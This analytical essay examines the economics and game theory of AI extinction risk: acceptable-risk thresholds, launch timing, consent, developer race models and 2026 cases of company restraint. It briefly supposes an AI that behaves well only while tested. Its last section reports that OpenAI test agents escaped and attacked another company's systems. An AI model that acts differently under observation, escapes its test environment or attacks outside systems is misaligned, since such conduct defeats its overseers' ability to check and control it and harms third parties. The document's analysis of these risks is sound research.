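With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people soon run out of things worth buying, while extra years of life keep their value. With γ at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones found that result unappealing, and much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

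Hubinger's 10% estimate is above the limit for a person with a γ of 2 who expects AI to bring only wealth, but well below it for one who expects AI to halve the death rate. A developer who believes such an estimate may therefore value his own life and still carry on, because he hopes AI will extend it.

Jones noted that rich people should be less willing to gamble for higher living standards, and AI executives are very rich. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6.99 to someone who consumes 100 times the average, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 0.07%. Money alone therefore gives a billionaire almost no selfish reason to risk extinction. If AI also halved his chance of dying each year, he should accept a risk of about 25%. He may also want to be remembered as the person who built superintelligence, or to hold the power that comes with it, and Jones's formula leaves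 out both motives.

### When to launch

Jones's rule compares launching immediately with never launching. A developer without rivals can also wait, do more safety research and launch later at a lower risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) studied how long people alive today should want such a developer to wait. He compared superintelligence to heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill the patient if untreated, and waiting for a better surgeon helps only if the patient survives the wait.

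Bostrom assumed that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly risk of death would be so low that people could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's limits are much higher than Jones's mainly because he multiplied life expectancy by 35 instead of two and, in this first calculation, did not discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, his formulas give a limit of about 44%.

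In the version with waiting, safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. A further year's wait improves a person's prospects roughly as long as

*r* × *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*),

where *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk, *p* is the current risk and *m* is the person's chance of dying that year. With 40 years left, *m* is 2.5%. Suppose that the risk is 25%, the top of Amodei's range, and that research lowers it by a tenth each year. The wait then cuts the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has a 75% chance of success, which costs about 1.9 points. Waiting is better, but only until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes less than three years. If research halved the risk every year, the average person should wait until it was about 3.4%.

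These thresholds depend on age. If research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, someone with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk is about 13%, while someone with ten years left should accept about 48%. A sick or elderly founder could therefore prefer a launch that would be a very bad bet for the company's young employees, even if they all agreed about the danger and cared only about their own survival.

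Bostrom expected safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligence existed but before its wide release, because researchers could then study the real system. He therefore favoured developing it quickly and pausing at the end, often for months or a few years. The developer could use a pause of this kind to test the system. Suppose that Legg's two figures are equally likely, so that the risk is either 5% or 50%. The average is 27.5%, slightly below the 29% limit in Jones's example, and launching without more information is worth 0.725 × 458, or 332, compared with 325 for never launching. If a perfect test could show which figure was right, the developer would launch only at 5%. That plan is worth

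0.5 × 0.95 × 458 + 0.5 × 325 = 380,

and the chance of killing everyone falls from 27.5% to 2.5%. A selfish developer with no rivals should therefore be very keen on safety tests, at least if it is prepared to act on a bad result. Real tests are far less reliable, of course, and a superintelligence might behave well only while somebody was testing it.

### People who would not have chosen the risk

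The patient in Bostrom's comparison would normally decide whether to have the operation, but if a single company launches a superintelligence, its leaders decide for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objected that Bostrom never mentions consent. He conceded that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thought a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubted it would get that agreement, and suspected that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

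People might change their minds after more thought. Bostrom pointed out that 170,000 people die every day, and that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Anyone who gives special weight to the worst off should therefore favour launching sooner than the average person would. A majority vote could deny a dying minority a treatment they would gladly risk their lives for. But this cannot justify imposing the risk on everyone else without asking them, and a company's own leaders should not be the ones to decide.

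Bostrom also left out people not yet born, and said his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Another replied that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which participants, asked without further explanation, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. That may well describe how people feel, but it does not show that future people's lives are unimportant.

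Counting future people usually strengthens the case for caution, but Jones found an exception. If AI brought unlimited wealth without making anyone live longer, the acceptable risk would fall towards zero as society gave more weight to the distant future. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk could exceed 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. Both results assume that the choice is between launching now and never launching. If a century of research could provide the same longer lives at a tiny risk, anyone who cared equally about all generations should prefer to wait. People alive today would lose by waiting, including the developer's leaders, who would die before the launch.

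### The leader's share of the loss

When everyone faces the same risk and can expect the same gain, population size cancels out in Jones's equations and doesn't affect the acceptance rule. A selfish leader with average wealth, health and tastes would launch exactly when the average living person would want him to.

But a leader probably stands to gain more than the average person. Suppose superintelligence would make an ordinary person's life 5% more valuable, and the leader's life 50% more valuable because he would also be famous and powerful. The ordinary person should then accept a risk of death of up to about 5%, and the leader up to 33%. At a risk of 10%, the leader's prospects improve by 35% (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35), so he could find the gamble attractive even if he loves life as much as anyone. Everyone else's prospects worsen by 5.5% (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945), which for 8 billion people is a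 loss equivalent to 440 million lives.

The population matters even more when a developer decides how much to spend on precautions, because the developer pays for something that benefits everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The total for 340 million Americans is $34 trillion. If a company's leaders and their families would together pay $10 billion to remove the same risk to themselves, that would be about 1/3,400 of what the precaution was worth to the country.

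Jones calculated how much a society should spend if it faced a 1% risk of extinction about ten years away. In his main case, spending could remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's output would remove a quarter. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For the United States, that would be about $4.6 trillion a year, more than three times the average yearly investment in scaling AI that Goldman Sachs expects. Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

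The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations and found that the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little about it. He called this calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations, but it counts everyone alive today. A leader who counted only his own life would spend far less, and even a public-spirited one could not raise $4.6 trillion a year.

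### Why people who see the danger carry on

Some people build superintelligence even though they think it could kill them. A cynical explanation is that somebody else will build it anyway, so they may as well get rich first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, thought this was partly true but not the main reason. A version of this reasoning applies even inside a company with no rivals, because one engineer can hardly change what the company does. Suppose an engineer's resignation would lower the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. If she values her own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $100 to her, while resigning might cost her a $1 million salary. Across 8 billion people, the same reduction would save 80,000 lives on average. Hundreds of engineers could each make this calculation and stay, although they would all be safer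 if they left together.

Habit may also play a part. Bridge engineers typically aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually compare estimates of 10% or 20% for the end of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares cite anaesthesia as a precedent. For more than two decades in the mid-twentieth century, anaesthetists accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's because it seemed low compared with the other dangers of medicine. Simple monitoring standards then reduced it. Anaesthetists could measure that improvement by counting deaths, but the developers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

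Yudkowsky and Soares also blamed optimism, which is common among people who start companies. They noted that those who expected alignment to be very hard did not found OpenAI. This selection can put overconfident people in charge even if AI researchers as a group judge the risk correctly. If ten people honestly estimate the same danger and only those whose estimates are below 5% go ahead, the people who build the system will be those most likely to have underestimated it.

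Some people may accept the argument for the danger without really expecting it to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected this of executives who talk about the end of the world without any sign of grief or horror. They admitted that this was a guess, and it is difficult to test, because someone who had decided after careful thought that the gamble was worth taking might sound equally calm. Their historical examples include Thomas Midgley, who poisoned himself with the lead that he insisted was safe. His case shows that an inventor's interest in his own health does not always protect him, but such stories cannot show how often inventors harm themselves, because people rarely tell stories about the ones who took care.

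Self-serving bias is another possible explanation. People whose fortune and status depend on a project tend to find reasons to think well of it, usually without noticing. Haggstrom suspected Amodei of such motivated reasoning, and thought glory and ambition probably drove him more than money. Amodei's estimate of the danger is high, which counts against the idea that he is deceiving himself about it. But bias could also affect the other side of the acceptance rule. A leader might admit to a 25% risk and still exaggerate how good life with AI would be, or underestimate how much a few years of waiting would achieve.

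Finally, developers may believe that their work lowers the risk. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are racing because they think no rival would be as responsible. A developer without rivals would not have that reason to hurry, but it could still believe that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hope for this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same argument in September 2026, though he also warned that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and favoured slowing down. A developer without rivals would have time to test the idea in small steps. It could build a slightly stronger model, use it for safety research, check the results, and build the next one only if the research had made that safer.

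## Why rivals may race although all would share the disaster

A developer without rivals can avoid the disaster by not building, so it weighs the full risk against the gain. If a rival is building the same thing, holding back leaves most of the danger in place. A selfish developer then weighs the gain only against the risk it would add by joining the race.

### The risk that one developer adds

Let *V* be what the prize is worth to the developer, *w* its chance of winning it and *D* its loss in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is *r* if the developer joins and *s* if it stays out. Joining is worth *w* × *V* − *r* × *D* and staying out is worth −*s* × *D*, so the developer joins if

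*w* × *V* > (*r* − *s*) × *D*.

Suppose that *V* is 100 and *D* is 1,000, so a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good. A rival working alone has a 19% chance of causing the disaster. If the developer joins, the risk rises to 20%, and the developer has a 50% chance of winning and the rival has the remaining 30%. Joining is worth 50 − 200 = −150 to the developer, and staying out is worth −190. The developer therefore joins, although its payoff would have been zero if nobody had built anything.

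A chief executive in this position could believe in a 20% risk, dread it and race anyway. The disaster would have to be more than five times as bad before the extra percentage point of risk outweighed the chance of winning. The decision is far more sensitive to the risk that joining adds. If joining raised the risk to 25% instead of 20%, the developer would stay out, because six extra points would mean an expected loss of 60, and the chance of winning is worth only 50. Nobody can measure how much risk joining adds, and a company that wants to join has a motive to believe it adds little.

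The rule also doesn't count losses to other people. If the rest of the world would lose 100,000 in a disaster, measured on the same scale, the extra percentage point of risk gives them an expected loss of 1,000, while the developer gains 40 by joining the race.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the disaster has no influence on the decision at all. Two rivals can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The system is safe with probability *π*. The leader pays a cost *I*, and if all goes well the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. The payoffs are

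leader: (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*) × *D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), a developer prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* / *π*, but deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

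With *D* at 1,000, a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. For a prize of 100, which falls inside it, deploying first is worth −130 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. Doubling *D* would leave the lower limit at 12.5 and raise the upper one to 512.5. In this model, a worse disaster therefore deters nobody and only widens the range of prizes for which developers deploy at an expected loss.

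Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not fire first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. But a developer that waits is as exposed to its rival's mistake as to its own.

The cancellation requires *r* and *s* to be equal, which is a strong assumption because it means the rival's system would be exactly as dangerous. Yet Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that needs another year should deploy something safer. If waiting reduces the risk, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose the extra year would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. With a prize of 100, the developer would still deploy first if the disaster cost 1,000, but would wait if it cost 2,000.

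Tan accepts that a developer has time to be careful if it can verify that its rival is years away. Near the end of a race, however, knowing a rival's progress could be dangerous, because a developer that is behind may rush out an unsafe system when it sees that its rival is about to deploy.

Developers often believe they are more careful than their rivals, which gives them more reason to race. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's will expect the risk to fall if it launches first. Tan therefore adds a "saviour premium" of *D* × (*π* for itself − *π* for the rival) to the value of going first. If the developer puts its own chance of safety at 85% and the rival's at 80%, the premium is 50. That exceeds the cost of 10, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. A larger disaster raises the premium and gives the developer more reason to hurry. Tan finds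 this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. At most one of them can be right that its own system is the safest, though each can sincerely believe it.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to require a developer to post a deposit before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make a selfish developer as cautious as the two players together would want, the deposit has to be twice the loss each of them would suffer in the disaster, which Tan admits no company or country could pay. Smaller deposits still help, and in the example one of 100 raises the lower limit from 12.5 to 37.5. The second is to share the prize. With these numbers, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it, and it would be surprising if the winner gave up that much. Tan also doubts that a smaller accident would frighten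 developers into stopping, because it would leave the winner's prize intact.

### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

Tan's cancellation works for any number of players, but other models disagree about what an extra competitor does.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

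Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* / *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also raises the risk by *ε*, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness counts.

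The results change with what the teams know. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for an enmity of 0.5:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When *μ* is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by abandoning safety. When *μ* is 5, skill matters much more, and all the risks fall. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own skill. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

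If everyone's ability is public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind, which is usually the case with five teams. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it is always safest for teams not to know these abilities. Frontier developers publish test scores with nearly every release, which puts them closer to the public case in the bottom row of the table, though they may keep their strongest models private.

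*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a crowded market is more dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

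Their model has a critical market size, above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain to an expected loss for a firm, but firms race even above that size. In a made-up example, the prize is again 100 and the disaster a loss of 1,000, and the risk of disaster is 6% with one firm and rises by one percentage point with each further firm. With four firms, the risk is 9%, and the winner's gamble is worth 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 1. With five, it is worth −10. The fifth firm still joins because its one-in-five share of a 90% chance of success is worth 18, while the percentage point of risk it adds raises its expected loss by only 10. By the same calculation, firms keep entering until there are eight.

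Firms race "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. They would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they joined the race. On this account, a leader who warns about AI while spending billions on developing it is not necessarily insincere.

More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may make firms safer when there are few of them, because each can then pursue both speed and caution. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a race with many firms and increase it in a race with few.

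In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about extra competitors, a year before co-writing the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. His example is the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists on both sides of the war worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He later let the work go on because the calculated probability was slightly under three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" and points out that an early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated.

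In Polborn's model, every player develops a version of the technology and chooses how far to loosen its restrictions. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one who values victory most.

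In his numerical example, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 / (1 + *N*² / (*N* − 1) × (1 + *π* / *N*) / (*α* × *π*)),

where *N* is the number of players and *α* says how strongly an advantage in strength decides the contest. The letter *π* now stands for the most reckless player's value of winning, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If *π* is 0.1 and *α* is 3, the risk is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If strength is far more decisive, with *α* at 30, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. All of these describe the safest stable outcome. Complete recklessness by everyone is also stable, since no single player can reduce the danger alone.

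Two players are the worst case because a small lead often decides a contest between two but seldom one between ten. Adding players does not reduce the penalty for going too far in the same way, since a player who dies loses just as much no matter how many others die.

Polborn and Armstrong's team mainly disagree about which reckless teams can cause a disaster. In Armstrong's model, the losers never finish their systems, so a careless team does harm only if it wins, which is less likely when more teams compete. In Polborn's model, every team's system is in use, so a reckless loser is as deadly as a reckless winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also assumes that newcomers split a fixed pool of resources instead of bringing their own.

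Today's market, with several companies' AI systems in use at once, looks more like Polborn's model. If one system could shut down all the others as soon as it existed, the race would look more like Armstrong's model. The difference matters for mergers, because reducing five developers to two would help in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied but do harm in Polborn's model.

But Polborn's reassuring result assumes that the most reckless player stays the same. Under Polborn's formula, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% when two developers each value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. It rises to 22% if a third developer joins who values winning half as much as avoiding one. A newcomer makes the race safer only if it is not much more reckless than the existing developers, and a larger field is more likely to include a developer that is much more reckless than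 the rest.

Some companies may also prefer to let others go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can cause a race to the bottom, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. They also show that competition can cause too little entry, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Firms can learn this way only from failures they survive, such as a rival's chatbot giving dangerous advice, and not from an extinction event.

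### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think nobody can stop the AI race often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by building no matter what the other does, yet both would prefer that neither built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description is often wrong.

The example from the start of this section shows why. Assume that a developer building alone runs the same 19% risk as its rival would, and otherwise wins. Its payoffs for two sizes of disaster are then:

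| | Disaster costs 400 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer builds | 5 | −109 |
| Both build | −30 | −150 |
| Only the rival builds | −76 | −190 |

When the loss from the disaster is 400, the developer should build whether the rival holds back (5 is better than 0) or builds (−30 is better than −76). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to stop would need somebody to enforce it. When the loss is 1,000, the developer should build if the rival builds but hold back if the rival holds back, because building alone would be worth −109.

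Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but will chase a rabbit if he expects his partner to. Both outcomes are stable, and the hunters' main problem is trusting each other.

The essay's own model gives each side an equal chance of winning and makes losing as bad as winning is good. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of disaster exceeds

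value of winning / (value of winning + cost of disaster).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold reaches 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. The essay is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the risk is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that nuclear weapons can sit unused in a silo, whereas building AGI amounts to using it, and the loser has nothing left to retaliate with.

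A developer without rivals would use the same formula to decide whether to launch, so an agreement to stop is stable only among developers who would not have taken the gamble alone. This condition is hard to meet for leaders who hope AI will extend their lives, because that hope raised the acceptable risk to 29% in Jones's example. When a reader of the essay raised this point, its author replied that government decision-makers do not currently think about life extension, but company chief executives might.

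The harm from losing to a rival affects how much trust an agreement requires, though not the threshold. In the example with a disaster of 1,000, the developer should hold back as long as it thinks the rival is less than 73% likely to build. If it would also lose 100 from a rival's victory, that figure falls to 55%. With a disaster of only 500 and no harm from losing, it is 24%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty, which the essay quotes, is strongest here. He argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind forever, and that a country could break out of an agreement too easily. A government that feared a secret project would struggle to be even 45% confident that a rival was holding back, as the second case requires.

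In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Katja Grace objects to comparing AI development to an arms race, because the winner might be the AI itself. She argues that whether a competitor should go slowly depends on how much the extra time improves safety, how much one competitor's safety work protects the others, how badly the losers fare, how much danger each additional competitor adds, and how the others react.

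Because each racer adds danger, stopping can be the best choice whatever the others do. Suppose that each of two systems has a 19% chance of going wrong, that the failures are independent, and that either one could cause the disaster. The combined risk is 1 − 0.81², or about 34%. A developer that joins a rival therefore adds about 15.4 percentage points of risk, which is an expected loss of about 154 if the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for that developer. The prize is worth only 100, so the developer should stay out even if the rival is already building. The essayist describes this possibility in a reply to a reader, and notes that the essay's main model excludes it by assuming that only the winner's AI can do harm.

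The strength of a company's selfish reason for caution depends largely on whether a second AI adds a new danger or merely replaces the first. If two companies train similar models by similar methods, their systems may fail in the same circumstances, and a company can tell itself that its own entry adds almost no danger. The second system also adds little danger if the first to succeed could stop every later one from doing harm. Selfish caution is much stronger if the systems have different flaws and both remain in use.

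Timing explains another disagreement. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of RAND, modelled the choice between racing and cooperating as a prisoner's dilemma that becomes a game with stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan, who cites their result, replies that their model describes the moment before a race begins, whereas his starts with the rival already accelerating. In the table, with a disaster of 1,000, a developer that starts in the first row should stay there, and one that finds its rival already building should build too. Tan's conclusion therefore rules out one side stopping while the other carries on, but it is compatible with an agreement that gets both to stop at once.

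### How people behave in a race

These models assume that developers calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Every Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The setback applied only if the player won or tied.

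The researchers had predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players often chose Unsafe even when it could give them a 90% chance of a setback. Their taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate task, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The rival's last move mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

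The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose slightly with a lead. The researchers examined all these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

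The experiment suggests that a race can speed up even if nobody is especially fond of risk. Each player risked only a private setback, so the experiment does not test whether people ignore a disaster that everyone would share. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread. When Unsafe play carried little risk, the strategy that always chose it did best. At the highest risk, the best strategy began with Safe and then responded to the opponent's last move. People who copy each other can escalate a race, but they can also slow it down if one of them acts safely first.

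### When a promise to slow down makes rivals slow too

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course. UChicago Harris explains that if the commitment is convincing, rivals should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. A firm hurries because somebody else might arrive first, so it has less reason to hurry when its main rival slows down.

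In Armstrong's model, when all abilities are public, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the second team credibly gives up some of its ability, for instance by handing back computing power, and the lead grows to 0.3, the leader raises its safety level to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The second team would have lost anyway, and its expected payoff triples from 0.1 to 0.3 because it is more likely to survive the leader's success.

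Suppose instead that the leader has a lead of 0.3 and makes a binding promise of full safety. The second team can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, which it prefers to losing. The risk of disaster falls from 40% to about 30%, because the second team no longer needs to be so reckless to win. But the leader's expected payoff drops from 0.6 to about 0.35, so a selfish leader would not make this promise unless the others did too.

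This example bears on Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause, which was that the least careful companies would set the pace if it paused. In the example, those companies do set the pace, but they are more careful than they were before the pause. Anthropic could reply that real rivals may not become more careful when a competitor drops out, especially if several others remain. With six companies in the race, one company's pause removes only part of the pressure on the other five.

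Rivals must also be able to believe the promise. A developer that slows down because of a policy its competitor can rewrite next month may lose the race for nothing. The developer runs less risk if the competitor has sold its chips or must obey a regulator. Even a believable promise will not stop a rival that would gain from building alone, as in the example with a disaster of 400. It might make that rival less hasty, but a complete stop would need a rule that binds both. Bueno de Mesquita argued that companies may support such rules for selfish reasons, because common limits relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

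In Polborn's model, a promise of restraint helps most when it comes from the company that most wants to win. That company sets the risk for everybody, so a promise from a more careful one changes nothing. If one developer values winning a tenth as much as it would lose in a catastrophe, and another values it half as much, both end up running a 23% risk. If the second could bind itself to the restrictions that two developers of the first kind would choose, the first would have no reason to take more risk, and the risk would fall to 6.7%. The second developer would also gain, since its expected payoff would rise from −0.04 to 0.17, where a catastrophe counts as −1.

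## What companies did when restraint cost them money

In most models of an AI race, a developer that slows down alone gives up part of its chance of winning. Several developers nevertheless delayed or withheld something in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Outsiders struggle to check such a claim, because a company disappointed with its new model could publish the same announcement as one worried about it.

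Restraint here means a delay, refusal or expense that lowers the revenue a company can expect and that its current customers did not demand. Building a model that invents fewer court cases because law firms insist on it is ordinary business, so it does not count. Neither does a withdrawal that a government orders. A refusal that unexpectedly attracts new customers still counts, because the definition depends on what the company could expect when it made the decision.

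Six decisions from 2026 are candidates:

| Decision | Cost to the company | Who confirmed it | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms (February) | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a threat to much more | Both sides | Goodwill among customers and staff |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public (April) | Sales to most customers | Anthropic | Scarce computing power, publicity |
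| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Later releases, extra computing for monitoring | OpenAI | Avoiding a second incident |
| OpenAI rules out a share listing in 2026 (September) | Less new capital, but no sales | Sam Altman | A poor market for new shares |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material (October) | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Moonshot | Less trouble with governments |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Dario Amodei | Protecting the model from theft |

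### Anthropic's two refusals

The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case, because the government announced the penalty in advance. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei publicly refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

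Even if the Pentagon had spent all $200 million in one year, that would have added only about 2% to Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025. The label threatened far more of the company's revenue. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

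Consumers rewarded the refusal, and Claude rose to first place among the free apps in Apple's American store that weekend. Anthropic's run rate also more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, but most of its revenue comes from businesses, so the dispute probably explains little of that growth. Anthropic may have hoped for some goodwill, but it could hardly have counted on enough to make up for losing billions. In the autumn, its prospectus still listed the dispute as a risk to sales. The two limits also mostly protect people who have no contract with Anthropic to cancel.

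In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a few dozen organisations that maintain important programs, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Most existing customers would presumably have wanted to buy the model, and no law prevented Anthropic from selling it.

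Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep the release small. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic seems to have been short of computing power that spring, so it might have had to ration the model anyway. Limiting a model to selected companies is also good advertising. These reasons suggest that Anthropic gave up less revenue than it might appear, but they do not easily explain why it chose organisations that repair software over those willing to pay the most.

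### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and attacked another company's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's safety policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quoted Altman as writing, "We care very deeply about AI safety." He added that the field needed shared standards but that OpenAI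 would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

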